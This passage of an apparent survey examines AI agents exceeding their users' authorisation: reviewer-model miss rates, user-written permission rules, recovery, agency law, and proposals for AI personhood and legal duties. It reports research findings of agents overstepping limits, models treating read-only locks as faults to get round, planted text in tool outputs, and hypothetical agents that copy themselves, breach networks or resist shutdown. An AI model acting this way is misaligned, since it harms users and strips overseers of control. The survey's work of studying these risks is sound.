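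These results probably understate how well reviewers do in ordinary use, since the benchmark deliberately leaves its limits ambiguous. They also make the remedy look easier than it is, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and so were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the relevant limit before the agent reached it.

The results are consistent with Anthropic's much lower miss rate if reviewers recognise danger better than they guess unstated limits. Anthropic collected actions that its staff had refused or that someone had later flagged, and many were visibly risky. Deleting an old file, by contrast, looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that it belongs to a colleague.

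Even when limits are stated, reviewers can miss unauthorised actions for two reasons. First, they may lack the relevant information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see that output, because it could contain planted text. When Yang and colleagues let the reviewing models read tool outputs in a common test procedure with the limits stated, the miss rate fell from 9% to 2%. Designers therefore have to weigh missed actions against errors caused by planted text. Second, Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small.

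A reviewer can also fail when a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool also overwrites the project's source code, but Claude Code's reviewer allows it because the user requested that exact command. The paper's proposed system first runs the command in isolation and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. The report showed the damage, and the agent then copied the files safely itself. The isolated run added about half a second to each command that the reviewer allowed.

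### Rules that users write themselves

If unstated limits cause most of the errors, users could state them once, in rules that apply to every task. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make people choose between frequent requests for approval and a reviewer they can neither inspect nor control. Such rules would give people another option.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance,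 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach:

| How the group made decisions | Overreach blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | 54% | 10.0 |
| Own rules | 40% | 10.9 |

The difference between own rules and approving every action was statistically significant, but the difference between own rules and automated review was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

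Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Part of that gap comes from selection, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But selection can't explain all of it, because the rules group let more overreach through in total. Writing the rules may have made people feel that requests had already been screened, though the study didn't test this.

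The rules that did settle a question worked as intended. Sixteen "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without anyone having to decide at the time. People were understandably reluctant to write such rules, because a flat ban on spending money would also have blocked the airport ride that the day required. The categories for sending and deleting also mixed required actions with overreach, and only the private data category contained no required actions. A token scope has the same drawback when it covers both actions the user would want and actions they wouldn't.

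Automated review in this experiment caught every case of overreach. The model referred all 7 actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Good detection therefore adds little protection if the person reviewing the flagged actions approves them.

Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Yan distinguishes what a task authorises from what a person prefers, and a person can deliberately accept more help than the task authorises. The approvals for reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet are more worrying, but no participant's real messages or timesheets were at risk. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

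### Logs and repair

When none of these catches an unwanted action, the user has to find it afterwards and put it right. Public descriptions of agent systems have far more to offer on finding than on repair. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public artifacts, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded which safeguards each one made clearly visible:

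| Safeguard | Artifacts, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traces of what the agent did | 37 |
| Points where a person or rule can stop the agent | 6 |
| Independent checks of the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

The counts cover only public information. A company may have good recovery tools that it hasn't documented, and there is little reason for a benchmark paper to discuss refunds. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Still, someone choosing an agent using public information will usually find out that it keeps a log, but seldom how to undo the actions recorded there.

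As noted earlier, review after the act helps most when the act can be reversed. To put this more exactly, suppose an unwanted action does harm at a rate *h* until someone discovers it at time *t*, costs *c* to repair, and leaves a loss *R* that no repair can undo. The total loss is

*L* = *h* × *t* + *c* + *R*

Reviewing the log sooner reduces *t*, and better recovery tools reduce *c*, but neither affects *R*. For the trashed receipt, *R* is close to zero as long as the user looks before anyone empties the trash. *R* is similarly low for a coding agent's edits to a project under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file. Anthropic's design lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the reviewer because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later.

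Disclosed data and sent messages are different because they change what other people know. If the assistant forwards a salary list to the wrong address, the recipient can read it within seconds, and nothing the user does to their own mailbox changes that. Almost the whole loss is in *R*. A recall notice or an apology may limit what happens next, but that depends on the recipient's cooperation. Shi and DiFranzo similarly note that rolling back a coding agent's changes can restore the repository, but a message the agent sent stays public. After its incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the people it had contacted, but those people had already read the messages.

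The people affected may not have access to the log either, because it belongs to the agent's operator. A person who receives a damaging message may not know that an agent sent it or whom to ask for a correction. Whether that person can recover any losses depends on legal liability.

The inbox user can use these differences to divide the work. The assistant can move newsletters to the trash unsupervised, and the user can look through the trash once a week, but the assistant should have no way to delete messages permanently. For email to other people, the harness can deny the sending tool and let the assistant save drafts, which the user reads and sends. The user then checks actions in advance only when a later review would be useless, and gets few enough requests that they may actually read them. In Anthropic's experiment, though, people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early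 in a session, so each request also needs to make clear what the action will do.

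## What the law does with an agent's unauthorised act

Courts dealt with human agents who exceeded their instructions long before AI agents existed. The rules they developed, known as the law of *agency*, are a closer comparison for an AI agent's permissions than the rules about wills, because they concern authority that one party grants to another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US rules, which describes an agent as having "power to affect the principal's legal relations". A human agent's act outside that power has no effect in some cases but does in others, so the argument from wills only partly carries over.

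### A buyer who overspends

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop employs a buyer and privately tells him never to spend more than $5,000 on one order. The buyer orders $8,000 worth of chairs, and the supplier demands payment.

The buyer has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the owner wants, based on what the owner has told him or otherwise conveyed. His authority covers small steps nobody mentioned, such as paying for delivery, but not the $8,000 order.

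The owner may have to pay anyway if the buyer had *apparent authority*, meaning that something the owner said or did led the supplier to reasonably believe the buyer was authorised to place the order. Giving him the title of buyer or paying for similar orders in the past may be enough. The buyer's own assurance is not enough, because otherwise anyone could bind a stranger by claiming to work for them.

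If the supplier knew about the limit, the order doesn't bind the owner. But the owner can *ratify* the order by accepting it afterwards, either by telling the supplier or by acting as if they accept it, for example by selling the chairs. The law then treats the order largely as if the buyer had been authorised all along. To ratify, the owner must know the important facts, accept the whole order and act before the supplier withdraws.

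The buyer may also be liable. Someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, which lawyers call a *warranty of authority*. If the owner isn't bound, the supplier can claim its losses from the buyer, including expected profit, even if the buyer honestly thought he had authority.

| What the supplier believed | Effect of the order | Who bears the loss |
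|---|---|---|
| Reasonably believed, because of the owner's conduct, that the buyer had authority | Binds the owner | The owner, who may claim against the buyer |
| Relied only on the buyer's word | Binds the owner only after ratification | Otherwise the buyer, under the warranty |
| Knew about the limit | Binds the owner only after ratification | Otherwise the supplier |

The owner's instruction, which was the same in all three cases, removed the buyer's permission to place the order but didn't always remove his power to do so. A buyer with apparent authority is like the former priest whose forbidden Mass is still valid. Hart's point that nullity is part of a power-conferring rule still holds, but the rule here depends on what outsiders could reasonably believe as well as on what the principal granted.

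The law does this with good reason, because trade would be slow if suppliers had to investigate every buyer's private instructions, and the owner chose the buyer and can supervise him. The law therefore leaves much of the supervision to the principal, and it discourages the agent from exceeding his authority because he may have to pay for doing so. So the part of the law that most resembles a tool scope relies on both monitoring and liability.

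Publishing agents' limits would reduce this reliance. *How to Count AIs* proposes a public registry of agents. If sellers could check an agent's limit there, they would struggle to argue that they had reasonably believed it was higher.

### A program as the user's instrument

These rules don't apply directly to an AI agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, meaning an individual or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. Its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

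Unless lawmakers adopt one of the proposals for AI personhood, an AI agent gives no warranty of authority and owes no damages. When it exceeds its instructions, the loss falls on its user, on the other party or on a company that built or supplied it. The user may also be unable to argue, as the shop owner could, that somebody else placed the order without authority, because a person whose instrument places an order seems to have placed it themselves.

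Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people without treating the system as a person. Contract law has never required proof of private intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. For automated contracts, Gervais and Nay treat the decision to use the system for transactions as the necessary intention.

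Desai and Riedl think applying agency law directly to software is a mistake. They instead use that law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority. They doubt that incentives and penalties are the way to control software, and rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a service. On either view, some person or company remains answerable for what the agent does.

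### Electronic agents and their errors

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, covers contracts made by software. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts, but only if the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind.

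The drafters' commentary on the 1999 Act calls an electronic agent a tool and holds its user generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt.

The Act's rule about errors covers mistakes that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's program. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated site can escape the order if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. If the customer's own assistant orders 100, the customer has made no such error, so the rule doesn't obviously apply.

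That customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy or the ordinary law of mistake. US courts rarely release someone from a contract over a one-sided mistake unless the other party knew or should have known about it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Desai and Riedl cite a 2025 column by Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*, whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Fowler had asked it only to find cheap ones, but the grocer could not have known this from the order.

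The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with surprising behaviour. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes each action to the person who used the system for that purpose. A separate article covers unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

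- The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Under this test, an order for $31 eggs would probably stand, but one for $31,000 eggs probably would not. The user's private limit again matters only if the other side had reason to notice something was wrong. The model law starts from attribution rather than authority, but its result is close to that of apparent authority.

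The first condition may become difficult for users of AI agents to meet. Agents overstepped their authorisation in about a fifth of the runs on AuthorizationBench, so a seller could argue that an informed user should expect some overreach. A court might answer that a user can expect occasional mistakes without expecting a particular one.

### A chatbot that misstated a fare policy

A company can also lose money because of an agent that had no power to change anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a case about the chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, read in the chatbot's reply that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

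Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

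The tribunal based the airline's liability on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had changed the fare policy, so the limit on the chatbot's power stayed in place, but the airline still had to pay for the loss the false statement caused. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but a company that lets an agent talk to customers can't safely assume that its internal limits on the agent will protect it from liability.

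Some companies accept such losses without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI tools sometimes got prices wrong, and who honoured the prices customers had seen. If those prices didn't already bind the company, honouring them amounted to ratification.

### A website that refuses the agent

These examples concern only the permission the principal gave. An agent that shops on someone else's website may also need the site owner's permission, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an owner who refused it.

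The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Such assistants click the same links and buttons as a person would. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that people can therefore use them on a site even if the site doesn't want them to. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that agents in its store had to act transparently, and accused the company of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued after technical blocks and the letter failed to keep Comet out, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

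Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook successfully sued a company that accessed its site on users' behalf. According to FindLaw, she considered that Perplexity's Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's authorisation, and that Amazon's refusal outweighed the users' permission. The Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

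*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. The federal statute applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Comet browser runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make users criminally liable.

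The ruling means that Perplexity, on these facts, probably wasn't the party that needed Amazon's authorisation under the hacking statutes. It doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a site owner's refusal. The court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Wilson Sonsini warns that the result depended on how Comet works, so a company whose own servers connect to the site could fare worse.

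Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter because the ruling relied on a particular account of how Comet communicates. By then the case was back in the trial court, and the contract claims were undecided.

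The evening before that filing, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, and that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing.

Users can decide what an assistant may do with their accounts, but they can't pass on a permission they don't have. If Amazon's terms forbid customers to use agents, a customer can't remove that restriction by instructing Comet to place an order. The restriction doesn't void the order, though, and if Amazon's servers don't distinguish Comet's click from the customer's, the order goes through like any other. Amazon can only refuse an agent it recognises, so the written condition is more like writing "delete nothing" in a prompt than issuing a read-only token,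 which would block deletions.

### A purchase and a deletion

Suppose an assistant has its user's saved payment card and a token that gives it full access to their mailbox. The user asks it to compare printers without buying one and to sort the mail without deleting anything. The assistant orders a $600 printer and permanently deletes the only copy of some family letters.

If the seller knew that the order was unauthorised, perhaps because the assistant wrote in the delivery notes that its user hadn't agreed to buy anything, a court could hold that there was never a contract. The user would owe nothing, the printer would still belong to the seller, and the seller would have to refund any payment. The court could cancel the debt without changing anything physical, because the debt existed only if the law counted the order as a purchase.

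The court could also find that the assistant had no authority to delete the letters, but declaring the deletion void wouldn't bring them back. Gmail had removed them by changing a database, and that change took effect whether or not anyone accepted it as valid. The court could still award damages or order a company to hand over a backup, if there was one.

Some effects exist only because people and institutions recognise them. Debts, ownership and marriages are examples, and the philosopher John Searle called facts of this kind *institutional*. Other effects, such as a broken window or an erased file, exist whether or not anyone recognises them. If *I*(*a*) stands for the effects of an act *a* that depend on recognition, and *B*(*a*) for those that don't, its effects are

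*E*(*a*) = *I*(*a*) ∪ *B*(*a*)

Nullity removes *I*(*a*) and leaves *B*(*a*) as it was. Nobody needs to police a rule about wills partly because almost everything a will is meant to do belongs to *I*(*a*). Many of an AI agent's actions have effects of both kinds:

| Effect | Can a ruling remove it? |
|---|---|
| The user owes $600 | Yes |
| The user owns the printer | Yes |
| The printer is in the user's hall | No, but the user can send it back |
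| The letters are gone | No |
| A stranger has read a private letter | No |

How a court can reverse an unauthorised payment also depends on who keeps the record of it. Banks keep the records of their customers' balances and generally obey court orders to correct them. Cryptocurrency balances are recorded by a network of computers, and a court ruling doesn't change those records. The court has to order the recipient to send the money back, which works only if somebody can find that person and make them comply.

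The two kinds of effect also call for protection at different times. A court can decide months later that an order never created a debt, but a safeguard for the letters, such as a read-only token, has to be in place before the agent tries to delete them. If the saved card has a low limit and the shop accepts returns, the power to delete mail could well be more dangerous than access to the card, even though someone setting up an agent may worry most about the card.

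## Where the legal analogy fails for systems without legal standing

A court can fine someone who forges a will and hear a complaint from a niece whose inheritance a bank won't pay, but it can't fine an AI agent or hear a complaint from one. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which don't. Wherever the law has ruled on AI systems, it has treated them as objects. An AI agent therefore lacks *legal standing*, which here means legal recognition as a holder of rights, duties and powers, not just the right to sue.

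The claim that permissions enforce themselves rests on an analogy between a tool scope and a rule that confers a legal power, such as the rule that a will needs witnesses. Everyone who makes a will has legal standing, which may be part of why that rule works. An AI agent has no powers of its own and may not care whether its acts are valid. It also owns nothing the law could take and can't go to court.

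### Whose power the agent exercises

When an AI shopping assistant orders a printer, the user owes the money and owns the printer. The assistant has no *legal capacity*, which is the ability to hold and use legal powers, so any power it exercises belongs to the user. Read strictly, then, a tool scope can't give an agent a legal power.

A lack of legal standing may matter less than it seems, because the law often lets someone without full legal capacity change another person's legal position. In English and American law, a seventeen-year-old can escape most contracts they make for themselves, but if a shopkeeper sends them to order stock, the order binds the shopkeeper. A company's board isn't a legal person, yet its vote to issue shares counts as the company's act.

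Roman law treated slaves as property, so they could own nothing and nobody could sue them, but their owners had them run shops and ships. Whatever a slave bought belonged to the owner, and Roman courts came to hold owners liable for the contracts their slaves made. An owner who had put a slave in charge of a business was liable in full. In other cases, a seller could often claim only up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund the owner let the slave manage. An owner could limit a shop manager's authority by posting a notice in plain lettering outside the shop.

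*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also discusses slavery as a case in which the law gave people duties but no rights, and rejects it as a model for anything. The Roman rules are useful here only as evidence that an act can have legal effect when the law doesn't recognise the actor as a person.

The comparison therefore holds despite the missing capacity, though the premise needs rewording. A tool scope determines which of a program's requests take effect on the user's behalf, much as the notice outside the shop determined which of the manager's deals bound the owner. The argument works equally well with this premise. But these examples help less with the other differences, because minors, directors and slaves are all people, who can want things and fear consequences.

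### Whether the agent wants a valid result

People find two witnesses for a will because they want it to be valid. They need a valid will to leave a house to a friend, since only registrars, banks and courts can transfer the house after they die. The witness rule can therefore guide them without a threat of punishment.

An assistant told to clear an inbox may have no goal beyond an emptier inbox. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". If the assistant's first attempt fails but it can remove messages another way, that failure gives it no reason to stop. In Lim and Neo's audits, models usually treated a read-only lock as a fault to repair.

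A defender of the analogy can reply that refusing a call doesn't need to guide anybody, because a refused call has no effect regardless of what the assistant was trying to achieve. This is true of every route the check covers.

Some agents also have tasks that only a valid act can complete. An assistant told to buy a printer fails if the seller rejects the order, so it has much the same reason as a person to place the order properly. *How to Count AIs* relies on this incentive in its proposal for an *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AIs run. Each of the company's acts would need a digital certificate, and an act without one would have no legal effect. An AI manager seeking a loan would have to use the certificate, just as someone making a will has to find witnesses.

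Nullity can therefore guide an agent only in tasks that need other people's recognition, such as loans and purchases. An agent can delete a file or read a private letter without that recognition if any route is open. For these acts, the checks alone must block every route, because the agent has no wish to act properly that would make up for a gap.

### What the law could take from an agent

The law backs up many powers with duties. It punishes people who forge wills, and it can bar a dishonest director from running companies. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on AI agents. By default, an AI agent doesn't value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter it. The same goes for damage to its reputation. A principal can stop using the agent, but this may be expensive if a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent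 resists being shut down.

Penalties may also address the wrong problem. The prospect of paying damages can deter a chief executive from disloyally favouring their own interests over the shareholders'. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence instead. A penalty would not deter a customer-service agent from giving a wrong answer about an unfamiliar case, because temptation did not cause the error.

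Developers could try to build agents that do value money, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent with its own finances could put them ahead of the user's. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve". Likewise, an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

*How to Count AIs* argues that legal penalties can influence AI agents whether or not they have feelings. According to the paper, agents already pursue goals that differ from their users' and need resources to achieve them, so a competent agent will try to avoid having a court take those resources away. The law already fines companies, which have no feelings either.

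On this view, the harder problem is penalizing the right AI. In the paper's example, a user asks for faster home internet. The user's assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. An A-corp would give the law a lasting entity to penalize, with property of its own. According to the paper, the AIs running it would probably share control only with others that have the same goals, since they would otherwise risk losing resources they need.

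An A-corp can still lose no more than it owns. If a claim for harm *H* succeeds with probability *p*, and the company has assets *A*, its expected loss is

*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose an agent could prevent $50,000 of damage to a client's records by paying $1,500 for a backup, and the client's claim would succeed half the time. A company with $100,000 expects to lose $25,000 without the backup, so it should pay. A company with $2,000 expects to lose only $1,000, so it saves money by taking the risk. Sellers in Rome faced a similar limit when they could claim no more than the value of the peculium. Legislators could require companies to hold minimum assets or insurance, but somebody would have to check that each company did.

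There is little evidence that such penalties would deter current agents. In the simulated town described earlier, sanctions did little to stop the worst offender, but they were too weak to deter even an agent that weighed them against its gains. To be deterred, an agent would have to connect what it is doing now with a court's judgment that might come months later.

The law can still hold people responsible for what an agent does. A board cannot be imprisoned, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their own duties, and that courts and regulators can disqualify them. An AI agent has no directors, so the nearest equivalents are the people who built, configured or deployed it. They may be better targets than the agent for enforcing limits on tool use, because a person who has to pay for the damage can choose an access token with narrower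 permissions next time.

### Suing, being sued and contesting a limit

Legal powers can be contested. If a registrar wrongly rejects a will, the executor can go to court, and a judge may decide that the second signature was valid. An AI agent whose request is rejected by Gmail gets an error message and has no right to a hearing.

However, the user can usually act on the agent's behalf. An adult can bring a minor's case to court, directors can authorise a company's lawsuit, and a Roman owner could sue on a contract that a slave had made. If an inbox assistant needs to delete something, the user can issue a token with broader permissions. Users may not want an agent that argues about its limits, since it might talk them into a bad decision.

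The lack of a hearing is a more serious problem for the user. Google chooses which scopes Gmail offers, and a user who wants a "delete newsletters only" scope has no obvious court to ask for it. When a will fails on a technicality, a judge can at least consider what the rule is for.

Agents can't be sued either, which matters most when nobody can find a responsible human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and runs for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has nobody to claim compensation from. The paper proposes borrowing from maritime law. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize the AI's funds or "arrest" its software.

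Leibo and colleagues describe a lawsuit against a ship as treating the ship as a person. Alexander and colleagues interpret lawsuits against things differently. They explain that the court in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) had authority to decide who should have the wine, but didn't hold the casks responsible or give them legal standing. If that is right, a court might be able to seize an ownerless agent's funds without recognising the agent as a person, and anyone the agent harmed would mainly need a court with authority over those funds.

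In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects advanced agents to make heavy use of contracts and courts whatever their formal status. In one example, a start-up's research agent buys market data and files a claim when the seller fails to deliver. At present the start-up would have to be the claimant, so the agent would again be relying on someone else's legal standing.

### Duties without personhood

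The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that current law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI to follow it is a bit like saying "cows should follow the law". O'Keefe and colleagues propose a category of *legal actors*, who have legal duties and whose actions the law attributes to them. A legal actor need not be a legal person, because having duties doesn't logically require having rights.

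One objection is that an AI system is a tool, and people don't hold a knife responsible for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They argue that an agent able to reason about the law and adjust its behaviour is more like that knife than an ordinary one. Another objection is that many offences require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an intention may consist largely of a disposition to pursue some end, and that courts already infer people's intentions from what they do.

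A simpler alternative is to say that an AI "broke the law" whenever a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. O'Keefe considers this workable but fragile. An agent may copy itself, erase its memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The approach also doesn't work for laws written only for AI systems, because no human could break them.

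Giving AI agents legal duties could help victims even if the duties had no effect on the agents' motives. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong, and a program that owes no duties can't commit one. A victim can therefore use this rule against the company that deployed the program only if the program has duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, particularly for government work, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. This is closer to a licensing rule than a criminal code. Because it doesn't rely on punishing AI agents, it avoids much of the difficulty with fines and prison.

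However, the proposal would do little to enforce most users' permissions. It covers important parts of constitutional and criminal law, but an assistant that trashes a receipt has only gone against what its user wanted. Legislators could add a duty to obey the principal, like the one human agents owe, but the assistant would still have to work out which messages the user wanted to keep.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) praises the idea of building agents that can hardly break the law, but also objects on technical grounds that models trained by deep learning aren't code in the usual sense and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. The measurements of how often models overstep written limits support this objection. A law-following agent would probably break fewer rules than other agents, but its duties would still depend on its training.

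### Rules as reasons and rules as prices

In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent loyal only to its principal would treat the law this way. It would obey only when getting caught would harm its principal more than the crime would help.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer what Hart called the *internal point of view*. Someone who takes this view accepts a rule as a standard for guiding their own conduct and criticising other people's, but needn't think the rule is morally right. Whether an AI system can really accept a rule is disputed, but O'Keefe and colleagues only ask developers to build agents that act as someone who accepts it would. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the possibility of building such agents for situations that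 existing laws don't fit well, such as large numbers of agents learning to get round rules against market manipulation.

The idea has some experimental support. In the purchasing tests and lock audits described earlier, several models responded better to a plainly stated rule than to one with a small fine attached or to a removable lock. A model trained to treat limits as reasons would probably also respond better to ordinary software refusals. If Gmail blocked a deletion, for example, the model would ask the user instead of looking for another token.

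Even so, this is a trained disposition, so like obedience to written instructions it can supplement a check but not replace one.

Hart thought that ordinary citizens could obey the law for any reason, but that a legal system needs officials who accept its basic rules as shared standards. This acceptance may matter more when AI agents replace the clerks and officials who refuse invalid acts.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite Alexander Hamilton's argument in *The Federalist* that an act is void if it exceeds delegated authority. They also point out that a leader trying to seize power needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. If AI agents did that work and obeyed every order, a void order could have the same practical effect as a valid one. The argument from wills depends on somebody reliable examining each act, which would not happen if the agents simply obeyed.

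### Proposals for personhood and bills against it

The law currently deals with harm from AI systems by looking for a responsible human or company. Gervais and Nay's account of contracts, described earlier, takes this approach, and *How to Count AIs* quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the main question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings". Victims then have someone with assets to claim from, and users have a reason to set limits carefully. This approach works less well when an agent does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or when its owner has disappeared.

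Several writers would therefore give AI systems some features of personhood. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart. An AI could be sanctioned without being able to vote, for example, and nobody would have to settle whether it was conscious. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, suggests that AI systems operate through companies with limited purposes, each inside a holding company that humans control. The humans could reverse the arrangement, and the holding company would bear the ultimate liability. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is in development.

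A Technical.ly article warns that if one US state allowed a limited liability company with no human members, an AI could run it across the whole country, because courts judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. The article recommends making AI subject to existing laws before adding new ones.

Alexander and colleagues think these debates often confuse two kinds of person. The law creates companies as persons and can abolish them, whereas human beings exist independently of the law, which recognises them as persons because of what they are. International bodies call this recognition of human beings *legal identity*, and it brings basic rights such as life and due process. Giving an AI system a company to run would be very different from giving it its own legal identity. Alexander and colleagues accept that courts may be able to manage today's disputes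 while treating AI systems as objects, but they expect this to produce contradictory rulings as some future systems become more autonomous and humanlike.

In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo separate the question of rights from whether an AI system is conscious. Their arguments for rights include making responsibility easier to assign and preventing companies from gaining too much power. They also consider the objection that duties alone would be enough. The objection seems strong for controlling what an agent does, since none of the checks described so far requires the agent to have rights.

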